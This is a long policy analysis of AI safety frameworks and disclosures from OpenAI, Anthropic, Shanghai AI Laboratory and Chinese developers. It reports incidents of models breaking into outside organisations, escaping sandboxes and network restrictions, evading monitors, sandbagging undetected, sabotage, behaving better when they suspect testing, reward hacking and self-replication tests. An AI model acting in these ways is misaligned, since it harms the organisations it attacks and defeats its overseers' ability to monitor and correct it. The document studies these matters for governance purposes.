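OpenAI went through most of these steps in public with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The first is that the model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

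People were already arguing about this wording before Astra. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether the models involved had reached the Critical level. One said a plain reading of the threshold would suggest they had, but Fortune also reported that the language was vague enough to dispute. OpenAI did not answer directly, and it still rates GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High, one level below Critical.

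On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert advice. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

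The delays that followed are better evidence of caution than the announcement, which could also serve as advertising. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation required for the monitored activity. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident, so we can't tell how much of it resulted from the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify that the company paused.

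In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of developing attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

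The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the post gives details only for browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have tested others and had understandable reasons for not saying so, but readers can't tell how many it thought were enough. The perfect score also shows a danger in relying on benchmarks alone, as xAI's framework largely does, because a developer may have to replace a test as soon as its answers get into the training data.

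OpenAI then had to decide whether it could release a Critical model. It considered whether people could misuse Astra to cause severe harm, and whether Astra could cause such harm through actions that nobody had authorised. To assess misuse, it ran a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, it set up decoy systems and watched whether the models would attack them instead of doing their assigned task. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

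OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low. A refusal rate of 91.5% means the model didn't refuse 8.5% of the test requests, although OpenAI also uses other protections, including classifiers (automated filters) and monitoring that can stop a task.

OpenAI did limit access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model went to selected organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The "Critical" label led to a few weeks of extra work, a limit on one set of abilities and a general release, though a Chinese official reading the word might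 expect OpenAI to keep such a model off the market.

OpenAI admits in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and Astra is better at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks.

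OpenAI has revised the card several times since. On 9 September, six days after publication, it added an explanation of how the decoy tests related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that a lack of failures in tests did not show that the model would be reliable elsewhere. The company later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

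### What one Anthropic card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model that Anthropic offers in two forms. Fable is available to the public and has filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The card covers tests for dangerous capabilities and political bias, as well as tests of how the model handles everyday harmful requests and users' wellbeing.

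Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore released Fable with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

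The next version's card gives a better idea of the evidence behind such a finding. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the model for demanding scientific tasks. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

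Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic does not say what higher score would have changed its conclusion. The criticism is fair, because readers can see the scores rising from one model to the next without knowing how close they are to the threshold.

The finding on automated AI research is more contested. In September, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos 5.1 to be low because the model remained well below the level of its human researchers, and METR's outside tests were consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, added that the company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. According to Mowshowitz, by November METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company, and possibly as much as 3. He argued that Anthropic could not then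 be confident that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, although he considered the two reasonably close in ability.

Anthropic also rates the risk that misalignment will lead to catastrophe. With Mythos 5.1 it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the rating with eight numbered claims. One is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

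That weakness came up again in November. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the model behaving better when it thinks it is being watched, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design also tested the model before release.

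Anthropic's system cards include unfavourable results. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, when working as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

Some information stays private. Anthropic redacted parts of its August Risk Report and identified some unreleased models only by labels such as "Model 2". Outsiders can try Fable, but they need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, the less restricted version, and check its results. The public depends on outside reviewers for information about the redacted parts. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

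### What the companies admitted in 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the July break-in, on 16 July. That was three days after the attack ended, according to the dates in OpenAI's later technical report. The following week, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the exercise, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests. It has never publicly named the unreleased model, which it has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

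On 18 August, OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or use of a model with access to tools. The Next Web, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, took this to mean that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI didn't quite say that in its post, but it described a gap in monitoring that readers of its earlier safety documents could easily have missed.

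OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation followed in late August, about six weeks after the attack. The company, the victim and an outside investigator have all given accounts, which makes this the best-checked of the year's disclosures. But because Hugging Face had already gone public, we can't tell whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack unprompted.

A smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had described it by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The article was based on a post by OpenAI, not on an independent investigation.

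Anthropic took longer to disclose its first incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed the earliest incident at least three months after it happened. The announcement came less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission, though the timing may be a coincidence. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

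Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, it later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic also changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", which suggests that it no longer regarded the incidents as purely a problem with the test set-up.

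Public reports may not include every incident. OpenAI's May framework commits the company to reporting incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, but those reports need not be public. A foreign reader can therefore count only the incidents that a company chose to disclose or that someone else had already revealed.

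## What does Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk management framework say?

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework) in July 2025. It covers most of the same topics as an American framework, from choosing which risks to test for to deciding whether to release a model. The main difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote policies for their own models, while the Shanghai framework consists of voluntary recommendations for developers in general.

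The laboratory is a research institution that also builds its own AI models, including the InternLM series. AI Frontiers and Concordia AI both describe it as state-backed, and Concordia AI's list of CnAISDA's founders separates it from government-affiliated think tanks such as CAICT. Its director, Zhou Bowen, and the head of its large-model safety team, Shao Jing, both co-wrote its latest technical report, so the work has support from the top of the institution. The framework came out during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI. The state backing and the setting suggest that officials had no objection to the framework, but they don't make it a regulation.

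Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance and calls itself an independent social enterprise. The technical reports that apply the framework to real models are the laboratory's own.

### The six stages

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document from Concordia AI and Z.ai, describe the procedure. It has six stages:

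1. In risk identification, the developer works out how its model could cause severe harm.
2. It sets risk thresholds, which are the yellow and red lines.
3. In risk analysis, it tests whether the model has crossed a yellow line. It should do this before development, before deployment and again afterwards.
4. In risk evaluation, it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and keeps reducing the risk until the level is acceptable.
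5. In risk mitigation, it applies safeguards. For a yellow-zone model, these include checking who the users are, filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where people deploy it.
6. In risk governance, it sets up risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility, so that somebody makes sure the other stages happen.

The framework sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat, according to AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders. Loss-of-control risks come from a model's tendency to undermine human control, though the laboratory also includes cases where people gradually give up oversight. Accident risks come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements in places such as critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between widely used AI and existing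 institutions.

The term "systemic risks" could easily mislead someone comparing the two countries' documents. OpenAI uses it for all the severe harms in its May 2026 framework, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The laboratory would call most of those misuse risks. It uses "systemic risks" for harm that goes beyond what any single model's abilities would directly cause.

### Working a risk through the framework

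Under the framework, analysts judge how dangerous a model is by considering three things together, which the laboratory abbreviates to E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model, including the controls on it. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is the ability that would make the harm possible if the model had no additional safeguards. Analysts pay most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

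Suppose a small group with some scientific training wants to produce a known pathogen. The group is the threat source. It has found instructions, but its experiments keep failing and nobody can tell why. The bottleneck is troubleshooting, and the enabling capability would be a model's ability to diagnose the failed experiments.

How much this matters depends on the environment. If the group has to use the model through a monitored service, the developer can train the model to refuse, and can also watch for suspicious patterns and close the account. If the group can download the weights, it can remove the refusals and work unobserved. The model would get the same score on a troubleshooting test in both cases, but the second case is much more dangerous.

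The yellow and red lines follow from this analysis. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first technical report, defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to one. In the pathogen example, the red line might be the group obtaining a usable weapon, and the yellow line might be a model that gets the group past its failed experiments in a setting where nobody is likely to stop the group. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that should lead the developer to act while the red line is still some way off.

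The two lines divide models into three zones. The table lists the actions in the laboratory's report and the stricter ones that Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights.

| Zone | Models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green: below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring | Release the weights in full, if even maliciously altered versions would be acceptable |
| Yellow: between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment | Restrict or stage the release, for instance by starting with vetted researchers |
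| Red: past a red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced | Suspend the release; if the weights are already out, rely on hosting platforms and others to limit the harm |

The red zone's instruction to suspend development is stronger than anything in the AIIA commitments and resembles the promise to halt in clause IV of the Seoul commitments.

### How its thresholds compare with OpenAI's

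OpenAI's May 2026 framework and the Shanghai framework both cover biological weapons, but they set their thresholds differently. OpenAI's tiers depend on how much a model can help a particular kind of person, such as someone with basic technical training or an expert. OpenAI takes its release plans for the model into account later, when it chooses safeguards.

In the Shanghai framework, the method of release is part of the deployment environment, so it affects whether the model has crossed a line. Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration, societal resilience. For example, if companies that make DNA to order check each sequence for dangerous material, society can safely tolerate a somewhat more capable model. The same model might therefore be acceptable in one country but not another, or become acceptable in a few years.

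OpenAI's approach is easier to check because a tester can focus on the model and the people using it. The Shanghai approach probably reflects the real risk better, but it gives a developer more ways to argue for release. A company could accept that its model was very capable and still claim that its controls were good or that society was well prepared. Neither approach specifies exactly how much help with a weapon is too much. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment", and Tse and colleagues use the same phrase for what they recommend.

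OpenAI's "Critical" rating also differs from a red zone, which is a finding that the risk is unacceptable. "Critical" describes what a model can do, so OpenAI could give GPT-6 Astra that rating and still release it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework now covers risks quite similar to those in OpenAI's. Version 2.0, published in July 2026, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, according to Tse and colleagues. It goes further than OpenAI's framework on manipulation, for which OpenAI has no tiers.

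### What the laboratory found in July 2025

The first technical report applied the framework to 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese: two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. Nine were American, from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and one came from the French company Mistral AI. Thirteen of the 18 had open weights. The laboratory tested seven areas:

| Area | What the tests involve | Result |
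|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; carrying out an attack unaided | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting faulty laboratory protocols; dangerous knowledge, and willingness to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing opinions through conversation | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
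| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow developers' aims while secretly pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Making a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone in two areas. The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion because that risk depends on more than any one model's ability.

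One of the cyber tests was a "capture the flag" challenge, a standard computer security exercise in which the model must get into a server and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. It measures whether a model has the individual skills that a human attacker might want help with, such as breaking codes or finding weaknesses in a website. According to the February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory ran the models as agents in an isolated computer system, using challenges from a public benchmark called CyBench. Models with better general reasoning did better. They quickly solved many easy and moderately hard challenges, but failed those that required long-term planning or complex analysis of how a program worked. If their first attempt failed, they were usually poor at finding the error or trying another approach.

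This probably says little about the newest models, given the working attacks that GPT-6 Astra produced in OpenAI's tests about seven months later.

In the persuasion test, a model talks to a person or another model, and the researchers measure whether the other side's opinion has changed. They count a significant shift as successful persuasion or manipulation. The laboratory is most concerned about influence that is hidden, unfair or against the target's interests, but a change of opinion doesn't by itself show which methods the model used, since a model could also change someone's mind with good evidence. The many yellow results are therefore good evidence that the models were persuasive, but weaker evidence that they were manipulative.

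The biological result is even less certain. The laboratory's breakdown by test put protocol troubleshooting in the green zone and dangerous knowledge in the yellow. Troubleshooting was the bottleneck in the pathogen example above, so a model that knew a lot about pathogens but couldn't diagnose a failed experiment might not have helped the group much. The laboratory said it would need detailed threat modelling and more thorough tests before claiming anything further.

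Like OpenAI, the laboratory doesn't treat an uncertain result as proof of safety. But OpenAI has to decide what to do with its own model when it can't rule out a dangerous ability, whereas the laboratory was testing other companies' models, most already on the market. If one had fallen in the red zone, the laboratory could have published the finding but couldn't have suspended the model.

In the same report, though, newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, so the absence of red results in July 2025 is a poor guide to later models. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that several models had crossed a key threshold on its separate monitoring platform.

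### The February 2026 report

Version 1.5 of the technical report, dated 15 February 2026, covers 13 newer models. Eight came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The laboratory tested more of the Chinese industry than it had in July, but it did not include any DeepSeek models.

Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They left out collusion, as well as biological and chemical risks, on which the laboratory had said in July that it needed to do more work. The first version's introduction sorted models into zones, whereas the new one mostly describes what happened in particular scenarios and which remedies seemed to work, so the two introductions can't be compared zone by zone.

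To test cyber offence, Liu and colleagues added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, a benchmark of autonomous attacks, bringing it to 32 environments. The model must carry out an attack from reconnaissance to its final objective while adapting to defences, which is closer to a real attack than a single capture-the-flag challenge. They also tested a defensive method in which one AI system repeatedly attacks a network and another repairs the weaknesses the first one finds. They report that this method improved the rate of successful repairs.

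In the persuasion tests, ten new models each tried to change another model's opinions. The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. Liu and colleagues then trained models to resist manipulation, which reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without making the models less capable in general. That was the best result, so other models presumably benefited less. The figure also only measures how well a model resists another model, and the training would not protect a person talking to a persuasive chatbot.

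The new test of deception concerned "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of bad training data makes a model dishonest far beyond the subject of that data. In the laboratory's experiments, flaws in 1% to 5% of the data were enough to cause it. Reducing the share of flawed examples produced improvements that Liu and colleagues call "marginal but measurable". If that is right, a developer would have to clean its training data almost perfectly to rely on this remedy. The finding also matters to businesses that buy a model and train it further on their own records, since few could guarantee data that clean.

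In the tests of uncontrolled AI research, agents saved memories and built software tools as they worked. An agent could learn an unsafe shortcut, remember it and use it again, or create a tool with a security flaw that affects later tasks. Liu and colleagues call this "misevolution". Explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection, and agents still exploited flaws in how their work was scored and reused unsafe tools. The laboratory also observed agents running on OpenClaw, an agent program, interacting on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents. It tentatively concluded that this contact might not make them less safe.

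The self-replication test added limited computing resources and a persistent threat of shutdown. This is a better test of whether a model would try to survive than asking it to copy itself, although the researchers still designed the threat. The models may also have suspected they were being tested, a problem Anthropic has encountered.

The report is useful partly for these unfavourable findings about remedies. A laboratory that only wanted to reassure people would have little reason to publish that safety reminders hardly work. Eight of the 13 models were Chinese, so the laboratory was reporting on its own country's industry as well as America's.

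### Framework 2.0 and open weights

The version numbers are confusing because the laboratory has updated the framework and the technical report separately. On its website, "F1.5" refers to the February 2026 technical report, which was still the newest one on AI45Lab's *Publications* page in June. The framework went from version 1.0 in July 2025 to version 2.0 in July 2026. Tse and colleagues published the companion document on open weights that November.

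They wrote it because much of version 2.0 assumes that the developer stays in control. The safeguards for a yellow-zone model, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, work only when people use the model through the developer's service. Once people have the weights, the developer can't see what they do with the model, close their accounts or take it back. This gap is important for a Chinese framework because all the Chinese models in the two technical reports had open weights, except two in the February report.

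Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds lower for open-weight models, because a level of ability that would be safe behind a monitored service may be too dangerous to release openly. They don't say how much lower. They also recommend that developers test the worst version a skilled team could make from the weights, including one with its safeguards removed. They reason that once one team has stripped a model's safeguards and posted the result, ordinary users can download it.

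According to the research that Tse and colleagues review, few safeguards would survive. A small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and researchers have sometimes recovered it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer, but it isn't a complete defence because users can still include that material in their prompts.

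The document allows a developer to compare its model with what is already available. If the new model only does what people can already do cheaply with other tools, Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal. The Frontier Model Forum warned that this approach could lead to "risk creep". Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases, but they let each developer decide when the total risk is too high.

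Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of the companion document because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes the risk worse. An American reader might disagree, since the developer of a closed model can at least shut down its own service if something goes wrong. Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework does have red lines for loss of control, and Tse and colleagues say they will add the subject to the companion document if the evidence changes.

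### Has anyone adopted it?

The laboratory's reports cover models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but the laboratory can test a company's model without the company cooperating or agreeing to the framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison from that November, lists a safety framework for each of five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. If one of the three had adopted the Shanghai framework as its own policy by then, the institute would probably have listed it. The comparison also supports METR's count over the institute's other table, which lists Z.ai as having published a framework.

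Z.ai has since come closest to adopting it. Three of its staff contributed to the November 2026 companion document, which uses the Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines. This shows that people at a leading Chinese company have worked through the questions a safety framework has to answer. But the document describes what developers in general "should" do. It doesn't say which zone each of Z.ai's models falls in, who at Z.ai would decide that, or that Z.ai will suspend a release if a model crosses a red line. It probably doesn't count as the framework Z.ai promised to publish when it signed the Seoul commitments.

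Z.ai's conduct may be better evidence than its authorship. Tse and colleagues use its GLM-5.3 model as an example of staged release. The company cited the danger of misuse, let vetted security partners test the model first, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework recommends similar steps for a yellow-zone model. But Z.ai announced the release in August 2026, a month after version 2.0 of the framework and three months before the companion document. It could have been following the framework, or it could have reached the same idea independently and then helped to write it down.

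A Tsinghua University page of Zhou Bowen's publications credits the July 2025 report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". The page doesn't name the institutions, so the claim is hard to check, and "adopted" could mean anything from using one of the tests to accepting the whole framework. The laboratory itself has used foreign safety software, running some of its 2025 tests with Inspect AI, from Britain's AI Security Institute.

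The most surprising gap is that Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models but included none of its own among the 18 in its first report or the 13 in its second. The researchers wanted a range of prominent models, and may have thought that outsiders would distrust a laboratory's evaluation of its own models. The laboratory may also test its models privately. But an American developer that published a framework and then reported results only for its competitors would be asked why, and the same question applies here.

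The Shanghai framework gives readers in Washington good evidence that researchers at a state-backed Chinese institution take the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control seriously, and that they can test for them with methods American developers would recognise. It is weak evidence about the precautions any particular company takes. A Chinese developer could provide stronger evidence by publishing, before it releases a model, the zone it assigned to that model and the test results behind the decision.

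## What do Chinese companies disclose about the models they release?

Leading Chinese developers release most of their AI models without publishing any safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine of these developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. The firm found safety results tied to a named model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Nine models (1.1%) had such results by the time they launched. For 813, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure.

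These figures measure only what the companies publish. The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, as the short summary in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) also cautions.

### What the 3.6% measures

According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. It counted a release if the developer had published a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, toxicity, privacy, jailbreaks, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a general claim that the developer had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe.

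This is a low standard in one respect, because a score for how often a model produces abusive language would meet it. The 31 may therefore include models whose developers published nothing about weapons or cyberattacks.

Besides the 31 releases with results and the 813 with no disclosure, there are 13 that neither The Indian Express nor Arab48 explains. Their developers probably wrote something about safety that was too general to count, such as that specialists had red-teamed the model.

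The total of 857 needs careful interpretation because it averages about 95 releases per company, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has released. SemiAnalysis counted 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products. Leaving out the research models would raise the share with results only slightly, to 4.2% at most.

Variants could matter much more, because SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a developer releases a model in six sizes, plus a coding version and a mathematics version, and publishes results only for the largest. SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure in eight releases, although the developer might say it had covered the whole family. If all 857 releases came in families of eight, and the 31 results belonged to different families, about 29% of families would have a published result. These assumptions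 are invented and probably generous, but they show how much the headline figure depends on what counts as a release.

The strict rule makes sense because refusals depend on how the developer trained each version, and a coding model may answer requests that the general model refuses. Capabilities are easier to infer from one version to another, since smaller versions are usually less capable. If the largest model can't plan a cyberattack, the others probably can't either.

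The review also starts two years before OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card, so it includes models from a time when few developers anywhere reported such tests. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies by safety, because the companies name and count model versions differently.

The count also cannot be used to calculate the gap with the United States, because SemiAnalysis gave no American figure. The Indian Express says only that leading American companies have published safety reports for "some major frontier-model launches". These companies also release small and specialised models, so they would probably score well below 100% under the same rules.

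SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI covered all three when it released GPT-6 Astra. The finding doesn't rule out Chinese companies having published tests in just one of those areas. It is more useful for comparing the two countries than the previous finding because it doesn't depend on how many variants a company releases.

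### DeepSeek's late results

DeepSeek has published a document on how its models work and how it trains them. In it, Arab48 reports, the company says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and develops internal systems to manage risk. DeepSeek also says it uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and that automatic filters and human reviewers deal with some problems in the data. It admits it can't guarantee that its models won't produce false information. This account doesn't include any model's test results.

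DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, in January 2025. It published a safety evaluation of the model that September, in a paper in *Nature*.

According to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a Lingua Sinica article from the China Media Project, DeepSeek's technical papers show a jailbreak rate for its models up to three times higher than for equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed to have solved the problem with a "risk control system".

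The high jailbreak rate is believable because DeepSeek admitted a weakness by reporting it. Its claim that its system solves the problem is more doubtful, because staff at the China Media Project easily got instructions for making anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. The system also doesn't cover downloaded copies of R1, so the jailbreak rate without it matters more. People had been able to download R1 for eight months before the *Nature* paper appeared, so DeepSeek could no longer use the results to decide whether to release the weights, though users could still learn from them.

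DeepSeek did not clearly keep to the standard of its *Nature* paper when it released V3.2 later in 2025. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, criticises the company's lack of transparency about whether it had tested the model for safety at all. The article says V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but raises the concern that a later model would be, and that nobody would find out until the weights were public. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

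DeepSeek may do more testing than it discloses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, repeats a claim from at least one anonymous source that the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing a model but doesn't mention them. The claim fits DeepSeek's general description of its testing, but it is second-hand and unconfirmed. Even if it is true, outsiders don't know what the tests found.

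### Z.ai's staged release and its missing list

In the summer of 2026, Z.ai made what the newsletter Inferential Gap calls a "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In August, it also announced a staged release of GLM-5.3. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) ranks these unusual moves among the most significant steps on frontier safety by any Chinese model developer so far.

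Z.ai's spending on interpretability is a sign of its priorities and might help the company find hidden problems in later models, but it does not show whether GLM-5.3 was safe to release.

The staged release, in which Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, is more informative. Chinese developers have won users around the world by giving their models away, so delaying a release is a real sacrifice. The staging also suggests that Z.ai treats publishing the weights as a separate decision that test results might affect.

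Readers can't tell whether the evaluations could have changed Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3's weights, because Z.ai didn't say what results would have led it to withhold them. For example, it might have decided to withhold the weights if the model could break into a well-defended network without help. The phrase "after the evaluations" would be accurate even if Z.ai had been determined to publish the weights whatever it found. OpenAI similarly didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for Astra, but it can still restrict Astra, whereas Z.ai can't take back GLM-5.3.

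For a while, Z.ai also offered some direct evidence of the model's cyber abilities by publishing a list of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) that GLM-5.3 had identified. Z.ai claimed the list included only flaws that were already public. Security experts could have used it to judge how serious the flaws were and how much skill it took to find them, but they would also have needed to know whether the model or a person had found each one first.

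The list has since disappeared from Z.ai's website, according to Colville, who criticised the idea of "imagined convergence" between the two countries' pledges and is now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as evidence that Chinese companies can disclose such findings only as long as the government lets them. He may be right, since Chinese rules govern how companies disclose software flaws, but he doesn't cite an order to take the list down. Z.ai could have acted on its own to avoid trouble. If the state databases don't record which model found a flaw, outsiders will no longer be able to use the findings to judge Z.ai's models.

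### What companies admit about agents that cheat

Colville also went through the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026, looking for incidents like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. He found that all the companies were struggling with "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

The best-known example comes from the American company OpenAI. In 2016 its researchers, including Dario Amodei, trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted the agent to finish the race, but they measured its performance by the game's points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same three targets. It scored more points than human players without ever finishing the race.

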